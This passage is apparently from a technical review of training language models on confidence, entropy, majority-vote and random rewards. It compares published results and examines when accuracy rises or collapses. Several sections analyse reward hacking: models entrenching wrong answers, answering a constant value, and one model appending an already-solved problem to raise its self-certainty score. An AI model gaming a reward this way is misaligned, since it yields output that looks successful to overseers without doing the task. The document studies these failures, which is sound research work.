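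The definition concerns what could happen under a reward, so a reward can be hackable even when a particular run does no harm. Take a prompt with two possible answers, and let p be the probability of the correct one. Accuracy is p, and the expected majority-vote reward is the larger of p and 1 − p. A policy with p = 0.6 earns 0.6, while a policy with p = 0 earns 1, so accuracy and the majority-vote reward form a hackable pair. But a run that starts at p = 0.6 and steadily increases its reward ends at p = 1, where accuracy is perfect. A run that starts at p = 0.4 and does the same ends at p = 0, where accuracy is zero.

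Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. The proof does not carry over directly to majority voting, because it relies on rewards that are fixed functions of the situation and the action, which makes a policy's average reward linear in how often it takes each action. The majority-vote reward depends on the policy's own votes, and the larger of p and 1 − p is not a linear function of p. The inequality still applies if J₁ is the average reward each policy earns under its own votes.

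Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add two conditions that rule out uninteresting cases. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, since otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

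where R is the true reward. In one of their examples, a few autonomous vehicles help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. With ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. After training, the autonomous vehicles block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind them never arrive.

It is less obvious whether majority voting meets these conditions. Among the six solutions to the divisor problem in the first section, the majority-vote reward and the gold reward have a correlation of −0.71. On that problem alone, voting is not a proxy for correctness in this sense, and training on it would be an example of a bad reward, not reward hacking. Across a whole dataset where the votes are usually right, the correlation is positive and the definition can apply. Even then, the definition would not cover the first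 part of the decline on DAPO, when accuracy had dropped from its peak but was still above the base model's.

In the broad sense, reward hacking is any rise in a proxy reward accompanied by a fall in the true objective. Many people use the term more narrowly, to mean exploiting a loophole. DeepMind's (2020) post on specification gaming describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the red block over. *Proxy exploitation* here refers to this narrow sense, in which a model acquires a behaviour that earns the proxy reward without doing the task. A constant answer of 1 fits this definition well, but repeating the usual miscount on the divisor problem does not, because the model is still doing the task badly rather than avoiding it.

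Neither sense requires intent. Skalse and colleagues assume only a search process, such as gradient descent, that tends to find policies with higher proxy reward. Their examples include an evolved electronic circuit, which has no intentions but clearly exploited a loophole when it picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation.

The forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two uses of the phrase. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" means scoring highly on the training reward through a strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward. "Task gaming" means cheating on a task given in the prompt, for instance by passing the user's tests without solving the user's problem. Task gaming is closer to intent, since the post describes it as involving a measure of success that the model is aware of. Nothing suggests such awareness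 in the run on DAPO, where the prompts contained mathematics problems and the vote took place outside the model.

Only the narrow sense requires a new strategy. The same post counts trivial cases as misspecified-reward exploitation, such as when a reward makes a model use the word "genuinely" more often than its developers wanted. The model could already use the word and training only made it more frequent, so pure amplification also counts as exploiting a reward in this broader sense.

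### Overconfidence as a failure of calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q for every value of q.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and overconfident if fewer are. Here, a model's confidence on a prompt x is the share of its responses that end in its most common answer, max_a p_a(x). A simple measure of overconfidence is the average confidence over all prompts minus the share of prompts on which the most common answer is correct. This measure can hide errors that cancel out, such as overconfidence on hard problems and underconfidence on easy ones, but it works well near collapse, when confidence is close to 1 on every prompt.

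With enough samples, the expected majority-vote reward is max_a p_a(x), which is the model's confidence in its answer. Any policy that earns the maximum reward is certain on every prompt, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by its error rate. A model that earns full reward and answers 20% of problems correctly is overconfident by 80 percentage points. Of the 10⁹⁰ optimal policies for the 30 AIME problems, only the one that answers every problem correctly is calibrated.

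Much the same is true of rewards for low entropy, though the link is less direct. A model with zero entropy at every token always produces the same response to a prompt. If that response contains an answer, the model is certain of it, and the gap again equals the error rate. But a response made of highly predictable tokens may never reach an answer, and then the model has no answer to be overconfident about.

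Whether the collapsed model was overconfident also depends on which probabilities "confidence" refers to. After the collapse on DAPO, the model's token entropy was high because the text before the answer was almost random, so by that measure the model was very uncertain. But it was overconfident about its final answer, which hardly ever changed.

### Why the descriptions overlap

During collapse under majority voting, confidence rises because it is the reward, and accuracy falls. This is reward hacking in the broad sense, and it also widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. So a model can become overconfident and hack its reward in the same run. Overconfidence can also grow without reward hacking, as in the third row of the table, which comes from the worked example in the previous section.

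| Case | Overconfident | Reward hacking, broad sense | Proxy exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model used to answer the divisor problem with 9 or 10 and now always miscounts and answers 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model answers 1 to every problem, without any working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence rises from 40% to 93% while accuracy rises from 38% to 57% | Yes | No | No |
| Autonomous vehicles block slip roads to raise the average speed | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |

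The first two rows describe an overconfident model that has hacked its reward in the broad sense. They differ only in whether the model has learned a way to avoid the task, which is what the sharpening and reward-hacking accounts disagree about.

Published work often uses the two descriptions together. He and colleagues derive collapse from sharpening, but they call a run in which the majority-vote reward keeps rising while accuracy declines "obvious reward hacking". The two statements are compatible if they mean reward hacking in the broad sense. Shafayat and colleagues also describe reward hacking as favouring "confidently incorrect outputs", which is close to a definition of overconfidence, and they say that their method builds in part on the sharpening idea of Huang and colleagues.

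*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* combines both descriptions in one proposition, titled "Model Collapse". The first part is the convergence result from the previous section, that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's initially most likely response, y*, to 1. The second part is that reward hacking will happen if y* is not the true answer.

Training raises the reward and moves probability to y* in the same way whether y* is right or wrong. The second part therefore adds no new mechanism and is only a name for the outcome when y* is wrong. That outcome is reward hacking in the broad sense, provided the correct answer started with some probability that it could lose.

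The introduction of the same paper describes a different failure, in which a model could answer "0" to every mathematics problem and be rewarded by majority voting. That would be proxy exploitation, which the proposition does not predict. Under the proposition, the model converges on each prompt separately to the answer that was already its most probable. It would answer 0 to every problem only if 0 had been its most probable answer to every problem before training. Calling both failures "reward hacking" wrongly suggests that the proposition explains the constant answer, when it explains only how separate mistakes become entrenched.

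*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, explains the failure without using the terms "reward hacking" or "overconfidence". It describes a loop in which a confidently wrong model rewards its own mistake and so reinforces it, and traces that loop partly to rewards that are too closely tied to the model's own predictions. This account includes both a flawed reward and an overconfident model, and doesn't treat them as competing explanations.

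The remaining disagreement is about which answers gain probability. Exact sharpening keeps each prompt's most likely answer the same, whereas a model that comes to answer 1 on thousands of different problems must have changed its most likely answer on nearly all of them. The useful comparison is therefore between the final answer to each problem and the base model's most frequent answer to it. Showing that the base model could have answered 1 is not enough, because a language model gives almost every short answer some small probability on almost every prompt.

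A single run can also include both processes. Training on DAPO may have sharpened the model's own answers for the first few hundred steps, when accuracy rose as fast as it did with gold rewards. The model may then have switched to a constant answer when the reward and the KL divergence jumped. In that case, sharpening would explain the gains, proxy exploitation would explain the final collapse, and the model would have been overconfident through much of the run.

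## What rewards for confidence and low entropy achieve

If training on confidence only sharpens the base model, concentrating the model's probabilities as it generates text should produce some of the same gain without training. Models whose confident answers are often wrong should gain little. Agarwal and colleagues tested both predictions with three methods that lower entropy without using correct answers.

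### Three ways to lower entropy

In entropy fine-tuning, the model writes one solution to each problem, and gradient descent updates the parameters to lower the entropy at every token of that solution. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whole responses for either low total token entropy or high log-probability. The inference-time method adjusts the model's output probabilities as it writes, without changing its parameters.

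These methods can favour different responses. In the earlier example, opening A (probability 0.6) had three equally likely continuations and opening B (0.4) had only one. Entropy fine-tuning makes A, the likelier opening, even more likely, because it lowers the entropy of each choice separately, without accounting for the uncertainty that comes later. A reward for low total entropy favours B, because the entropies along a response add up to 1.77 if it starts with A and 0.67 if it starts with B. The inference-time method also works one token at a time, so it favours A.

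Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics problems and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, on 25,000 programming problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. RLOO, a method related to GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses.

| Training | Correct answers used | Mathematics | Programming |
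|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Entropy fine-tuning | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| RL, low token entropy | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| RL, high log-probability | No | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| GRPO, gold reward | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO, gold reward | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |

The token-entropy reward came within a point of the best method that used correct answers. However, Agarwal and colleagues stopped every reinforcement learning run early, based on validation results. Validation normally requires some correct answers, and stopping early means the table would not show a later decline.

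The gains depended heavily on the model. On MATH500, RLOO with gold rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 40.6% to 52.0%, while the entropy methods reached only 41.0% to 42.2%. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, all three entropy runs lowered its score from 22.4% to about 19%. Entropy training also did almost nothing for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at predicting a person's values from their earlier statements, where accuracy was 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% after. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method works only if the model is already capable at the task and its confidence correlates with correctness, as one would expect from the sharpening account.

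### Lowering entropy without training

At each position, a language model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and a fixed function turns the logits into probabilities. The inference-time method adjusts the logits directly, using 5 to 15 steps of gradient descent to lower the entropy of the resulting probabilities. It stops when the entropy reaches a minimum set between 0.1 and 0.5, then draws the next token from the adjusted distribution. The most probable token always remains the most probable, but the order of the others can change. A simpler alternative, adaptive temperature, divides all the logits by the same number, which preserves the order of all the tokens.

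This experiment is the paper's strongest evidence for sharpening because, as in Huang et al.'s best-of-N tests, the parameters never change, so the model cannot have learned anything. The table compares both adjustments with greedy decoding, the limiting case in which all probability goes to the most likely token at each step. The figures are averages over the same five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Adaptive temperature | Logit adjustment |
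|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 45.1% | 45.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.8% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% | 23.1% | 21.7% |

The gains count as evidence, but they are small. Each score comes from one response per problem. On the AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, logit adjustment gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct one more correct answer than greedy decoding. Scores on undergraduate physics rose more, by 3 to 4 points for each model. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went from solving 3 of 65 complete problems (4.6%) to 7 (10.7%), ahead of GPT-4o at 9.2%.

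It would be wrong to attribute the 18-point gain from training to the same effect, because the inference-time experiments used instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to answer questions in the expected form, while the mathematics training started from a model that had not. The Llama results are also hard to reconcile with Agarwal and colleagues' explanation. If Llama's confidence were a poor guide to correctness, concentrating its probabilities at inference should not have helped, but it helped more than entropy training did.

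### One problem and ten steps

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of similar size from training on a single problem. The method minimised token entropy directly, as in entropy fine-tuning, with 64 responses per step. After ten steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500 and from 44.1% to 70.3% on the AMC.

The problem is about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its stored answer is 12.8, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. The error did not affect the entropy loss, which never uses the answer. But choosing the problem did require correct answers, because Gao and colleagues sampled several solutions to each candidate and looked for one that the model solved about half the time.

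The model is unlikely to have learned geometry or number theory from a question about sails. The gain more plausibly came from a general change in how the model distributes probability. Gao and colleagues call their method a tool for shaping distributions rather than a way of learning. Consistent with this, the trained model did worse as they raised the sampling temperature, which spreads probability over less likely tokens. Accuracy peaked at around step 10 and then declined while entropy continued to fall, a phase they call "over confidence".

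The headline figures come from a favourable run. With identical settings, average scores differed by up to a factor of two between random seeds, and Gao and colleagues preferred a training temperature at which scores varied widely because the best runs scored higher. Other models gained less. The average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 29.6% to 37.3% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23.6% to 24.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model already trained with reinforcement learning on correct answers fell from 44.1% to 39.1%.

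### RENT, Intuitor and EMPO

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models with RENT, their method, which rewards low average token entropy. To check whether the models were only learning to present their answers correctly, they also trained each one with a reward only for following the answer format. RENT did better than the format reward in 25 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, accuracy was 76.2% before training, 77.4% with the format reward and 82.3% with RENT.

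Most of these comparisons tested models on the same problems they had trained on. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with separate training and test sets. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward by 10 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but the two were within about a point of each other for the other five models. RENT's advantage over the format reward is therefore well supported for problems the models trained on, but much less well supported for new ones.

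Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems with Intuitor, their self-certainty method, and compared it with GRPO, which was rewarded for correct answers. Intuitor raised accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, while GRPO reached 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark not used in training, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO lowered it slightly to 8.5%. Intuitor's gain on MATH500 came very early, with accuracy already at 61.8% at step 10, slightly above its final value.

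Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding for these tests, which rules out the simplest form of sharpening. If training had only concentrated probability on the token that was already most probable at each position, greedy decoding would have produced the same text as before. Training must therefore have changed the most probable token at some positions. This could still be sharpening over whole responses, which can switch a model from one opening to another, or it could be a new behavior.

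Such a habit clearly developed in one experiment, where Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty from a frozen copy of the base model instead of the model in training. At around step 100, the model began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. Responses became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. This is proxy exploitation, but it also meets Huang et al.'s definition of sharpening if self-certainty is the self-reward, because the added text raised the score computed from the base model. Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when they computed the reward from the current model.

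*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a third method, EMPO, which lowers *semantic entropy*, the spread of a model's responses over different meanings. A program groups equivalent responses, and each response's reward is the share of samples in its group. For the six solutions to the divisor problem, the answers 9, 10 and 8 would receive 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. EMPO is therefore a graded form of majority voting, and it can handle free-form answers if a small language model judges which are equivalent. To discourage reward hacking, it skips questions on which semantic entropy is very high or very low.

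EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, or from 33.7% to 51.6% in the NeurIPS version of the paper. It also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 32.1% to 50.1%. EMPO's developers attribute the gains to the model more consistently selecting reasoning it had acquired in pretraining, which is the sharpening explanation.

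### When confidence picks out correct responses

All these methods rely on a correlation between confidence and correctness, but that can mean several things. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence rose together during training. Since the training rewards confidence, any method that worked would produce this result. They also found that accuracy correlated most strongly with confidence in the last few tokens, around the final answer, and only weakly with confidence in the early tokens.

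What matters for training is whether correct responses are more confident than wrong responses *to the same problem*. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is small, and then rescales. If a fraction p of responses is correct, accuracy on that problem initially changes at the rate

p(1 − p) · (average reward of correct responses − average reward of wrong responses).

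In the table of six divisor solutions in the first section, the correct and wrong solutions both have an average entropy of 0.35. A small update on negative entropy would therefore make the model more confident without changing its accuracy. The factor p(1 − p), which Gao and colleagues used to choose their problem, is largest when the model is right half the time.

Models tend to be both more confident and more accurate on easy problems, so confidence can correlate with accuracy across problems even if it does not distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each problem, which removes any advantage that comes from the problem being easy. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor widened the gap in self-certainty between correct and incorrect responses on MATH500, but they pooled responses to different problems, so part of the gap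 may reflect difficulty. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) examines when changes in entropy during reasoning track correctness.

### Decline within eighty steps

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained several models on the same MATH problems as Zhao and colleagues, with the same KL coefficient, and continued for 80 steps. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH500 rose from 0.524 to 0.583 by step 20, then fell to 0.526, 0.496 and 0.454. With averaged log-probability as the reward, the same model collapsed before step 20.

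Not every model declined. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was pretrained extensively on mathematics, improved from 0.532 to 0.670 over the same 80 steps of self-certainty training. Qwen3-4B rose from 0.591 to 0.788 when trained on token entropy. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, however, fell from 0.636 to 0.496 with self-certainty and had no early rise.

For Qwen2.5-3B, Zhang and colleagues also counted right answers separately from correctly formatted ones. Their counts match the scores from the self-certainty run.

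| Step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

All of the early gain came from formatting. The model produced no more correct answers at step 20 than before training, but it put nearly all of them in the required box. Later, performance fell because the model produced fewer correct answers. This drop was smaller than the paper states, because the paper mistakenly gives the number of wrong answers at step 40, 235, as the number of correct ones.

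Zhang and colleagues explain both phases by the loss of *transitional words*, such as "but", "wait" and "check", which tend to occur where the model is uncertain about what to write next. On their account, training first reduces excessive rechecking and then removes the checks that catch mistakes. In one example, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the remainder of a polynomial division, −13x + 3, but kept questioning it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of token-entropy training, it gave the same answer concisely. After 80 steps, it added up the x terms wrongly, wrote −5x + 3 and stopped.

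This would help explain falls in accuracy that are too large for sharpening alone, because a model that stops checking its work can arrive at new wrong answers. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the timing fits poorly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the frequency of transitional words dropped most in the first 20 steps, from 0.007 to 0.004, while the model's score was rising. Between steps 60 and 80, the frequency rose from 0.002 to 0.003 while accuracy fell another four points. Putting the words back and measuring accuracy would be a better test.

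Zhang and colleagues also propose that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. They averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty as the reward. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved, while one at 0.436 barely did. But adding more of the instruction-tuned model presumably also improves formatting, which would leave less room for improvement regardless of entropy.

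He et al. object that entropy cannot predict when sharpening will help. In their runs, base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned models from the same families, yet performed worse and collapsed sooner. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of responses on which the intrinsic and gold rewards agreed fell almost to zero by step 200, while for a fine-tuned model of the same size it stayed above 80%. They conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and does not determine its outcome.

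The objection weakens the claim that high entropy is good for training in general, but it has little bearing on the explanation by transitional words. He and colleagues used majority voting as the reward in these runs, which *No Free Lunch* did not test. They also measured how long training stayed stable, whereas the mixture experiment concerned how much a model could gain. A model with poor formatting could improve quickly at first and still collapse early.

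### Under-measured base models

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including three on confidence rewards. Most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the developers' own reports or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. A better prompt, a few worked examples, a suitable sampling temperature or a more reliable way of extracting answers could have produced the same improvement without training.

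For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Agarwal and colleagues report a starting score of 43.8% and Gao and colleagues report 53.0%, both below the roughly 64% found in standardised evaluations. Measured from 64%, Agarwal and colleagues' gain with the token-entropy reward shrinks from 27 points to about 7, and Gao and colleagues' gain shrinks from 26 to about 15. These corrected gains are rough because Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without re-testing the trained models, whose scores might also rise under a better evaluation.

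Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but the base model had been producing repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts, so most of that gain is weak evidence of better arithmetic. EMPO's large gains are open to the same criticism because they also start from base models with no worked examples in the prompt. RENT's advantage over a format reward holds up, at least on the problems used for training, because both runs started from the same instruction-tuned model and were evaluated on the same test. The decline reported in *No Free Lunch* also holds up, because the number of right answers fell regardless of format.

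The inference-time gains are still evidence for sharpening, but they also support Chandak and colleagues' argument that a fair baseline should already use good sampling settings. Adaptive temperature is a way of choosing those settings.

Learning a format can be a form of sharpening. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B used the required format in 429 of the 496 MATH500 responses that Zhang and colleagues classified, or 86%. By step 20 it did so in over 99%. Training made a format that the model already used most of the time almost universal, as expected under the sharpening account. But this kind of sharpening does not require the model's confident answers to be right, since both correct and incorrect solutions can end with a boxed answer.

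The change in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rarely gave a usable answer to a chat-style prompt before training, is harder to classify. A coherent solution may still have been more probable than any single nonsensical response, in which case training sharpened the model towards it. The benchmark scores don't show whether this happened, because they measure how often the model succeeded, not the probability it assigned to each response.

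## Gains from random rewards and from a single training example

A model trained on a confidence reward may improve because confidence carries some information about correctness, or because almost any reinforcement learning would change some habit that had been hurting its performance. Training the same model on a reward with no information about the problem helps distinguish these possibilities. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*, assigning rewards by the equivalent of a coin toss.

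### Rewards unrelated to the correct answer

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems, and varied only the rule for giving a reward of 1. For the majority-vote reward, the base model answered each problem 64 times before training, and its most common answer became a fixed pseudo-label. In TTRL, the vote changes as the model does. For the incorrect reward, they kept only the problems whose pseudo-label was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. The table shows the gains on MATH500 from a starting score of 49.4%.

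| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The base model's most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Nothing in particular; each response has a probability of ½ | 21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers known to be wrong raised the test score almost as much as rewarding correct ones, so the gain on the test problems cannot have come from learning the answers themselves. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were nearly correct, so rewarding responses that matched them would reward mostly sound reasoning. The incorrect reward may also work partly as a format reward, because a response can match a label only if it contains a readable answer.

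The random reward took longer to work than the others. Runs that awarded a 1 with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 all eventually gained 15 to 20 points, so the two outcomes did not need to be equally likely. A probability of zero gave no gain because every advantage is then zero.

Unlike the Qwen models, OLMo2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI improved substantially only with gold rewards. Meta's Llama 3 models mostly gained nothing from the random and incorrect rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models, and it worked consistently on Qwen models but seldom on the others.

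The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, the random reward added 10.2 points and the gold reward added 15.3. That test has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three more correct answers. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than any of the models' training data, the rewards other than gold changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Programs that never run

Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to the model's habit of writing Python code when it solves math problems. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its responses to MATH500, and it also wrote the program's output, although it could not run code. For example, when asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly concluded that the answer was 3√13.

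Before training, responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time. For responses without code, the paper gives 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%. Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59%, roughly half of the observed gain. The estimate is crude because the problems the model first attempted in prose may have been harder. In a direct count, problems on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58% of the net gain, averaged over the different rewards.

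Two interventions suggest that writing code causes some of the gains. Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Rewarding responses for containing the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but helped other models little. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when only responses without Python could earn it. But the incorrect reward raised MATH500 accuracy just as much under the same restriction, so code cannot be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also mention a reduction in repetitive text.

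The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was less accurate when it wrote code. It used code in 92% of its responses and got 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of its responses without code. Forcing it to begin with Python cut its score from 41.6% to 22.2%. If random rewards amplify a model's dominant habit, they should not help this model, and the random reward was the only one of the five rewards that produced no clear gain.

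This looks like sharpening of a method rather than an answer. It is less clear whether it is sharpening in the exact sense, where each prompt's most likely response gains probability. The base model answered 175 problems in prose, correctly or not. Prose may have been its most likely method on those problems, in which case training spread the use of code to them from other prompts. Or code may have been more likely, and the sampled response happened to be in prose. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it used only one response per problem.

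With gold rewards, the share of responses with code rose at first and then fell, while the accuracy of prose responses improved. Random rewards did not produce this later fall in code use.

Changing a model's habits does not necessarily require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's post accompanying their paper, reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, within about two points of the gain from random rewards. Chandak and colleagues' criticism that base models' scores are measured too low applies here too. The random-reward gain shrinks to about 7 points when measured from the roughly 64% they cite for this model.

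### How clipping could favour likely tokens

Under a random reward, every response has an expected advantage of zero, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Most of the rewarded responses contain code, but so do most of the penalised ones, so the reward itself does not promote code. Any systematic effect must come from elsewhere in the algorithm.

Shao and colleagues propose that it comes from clipping. GRPO generates a batch of responses and then usually makes several updates from it. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch. The token's contribution to the objective is

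min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the response's advantage, ε is typically 0.2, and the clip function replaces any value outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range. If A is positive, the contribution stops growing once ρ exceeds 1.2, so the response no longer pushes the token's probability up. If A is negative, the response stops pushing the probability down once ρ is below 0.8. The opposite pushes remain active. A penalised response can still lower a token whose ρ is above 1.2, and a rewarded one can still raise a token whose ρ is below 0.8.

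Suppose the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of the response. When the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward push, which leaves an average of −½. Below 0.8, it removes the downward push, which leaves an average of +½. The table applies this to a likely token and an unlikely one.

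| Probability when generated | Current probability | ρ | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.71 | +½ |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.50 | −½ |
| 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.75 | +½ |

Clipping resists changes to the unlikely token in both directions, but it resists only decreases in the likely token, whose upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, above the maximum probability of 1. Slides for a talk, also called *Spurious Rewards* (2025), use the same figures. The same is true of every token whose probability was above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Random fluctuations that make such tokens even more likely can therefore persist, while clipping tends to reverse large increases in rare tokens.

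At the first update from each batch, ρ is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, either by deleting it from the objective or by changing the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch. With clipping, random rewards increased the use of code and raised accuracy by about 21 points. Without it, the runs showed no robust improvement over 650 steps, but results varied widely between random seeds and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. Clipping may therefore make the gain more reliable without being necessary for it.

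Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the June 2025 version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping bias as the explanation and code as one example of a behaviour it can amplify.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They define the upper clipping correction for a response as the total difference that the upper limit makes to its objective, and they prove a bound on its expected size. For a small step size η, the leading term of the bound is

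√(G − 1) · √(2e) · η√L / π_min,

where G is the number of responses in the group, L is the length of the response and π_min is the smallest probability that the policy gives to any token. They conclude that the correction is not a meaningful learning signal.

The bound supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, π_min is at most 1/100,000. For groups of 8 and responses of 1,000 tokens, the leading term is then nearly 20 million times η, so the bound guarantees a small correction only for extremely small steps. The bound also limits the size of the correction in a single update, while Shao and colleagues' argument is about its direction. Small corrections in a consistent direction could add up over hundreds of updates if the random changes mostly cancel.

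The two groups agree on more than this dispute suggests. A common first-order estimate of the change in entropy after one update is

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π_old(y | x), A(x, y)),

the negative covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage. With a confidence reward, likely responses tend to have high advantages, so entropy falls. With a random reward, the covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant. Chen and colleagues found that it does not, because the estimate omits clipping, and they show that clipping lowers entropy. Both papers therefore hold that training on noise can concentrate the policy. They disagree about whether that concentration is what raises accuracy.

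### One problem with a known answer

If the content of the reward matters so little, the number of training problems may matter little too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on single problems, including the sail problem that Gao and colleagues later used for entropy minimisation. Unlike that later work, this experiment was supervised, because it used gold rewards based on the stored answer (12.8 for the sail problem).

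To choose problems, Wang and colleagues trained the model on 1,209 candidates and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied during training. They then filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled eight responses to each copy. Training on the sail problem raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to 72.8%, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on a geometry problem instead raised them to 73.6% and 35.7%, almost as high as training on all 1,209 problems.

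Nearly every problem they tried, from several branches of mathematics, raised the MATH500 score by about 28 points or more. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong label and one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less from the sail problem, 5 points on MATH500, but training on the full set of problems added only 2.4 points.

The base model could already do most of the sail problem, usually reaching the final step, the cube root of 2,048. Of its answers, 57.8% were 12.7 and only 6.3% were 12.8, the stored answer. Training with the gold reward made the model answer 12.8 almost every time in fewer than 100 steps, whereas a majority vote would have rewarded 12.7. Wang and colleagues changed the label and found that this difference had almost no effect on the test score. The table gives the best MATH500 score from each run.

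| Training signal on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Stored answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| More exact answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong answer that the model could learn to give, 4 | 57.0% |
| Wrong answer that the model never gave | 64.4% |
| Entropy term only, no reward | 63.4% |

The correct label added about 10 points beyond what training achieved with no usable reward, and a learnable wrong label lowered the score by about 7 points. The other 27 points of the gain did not depend on a label.

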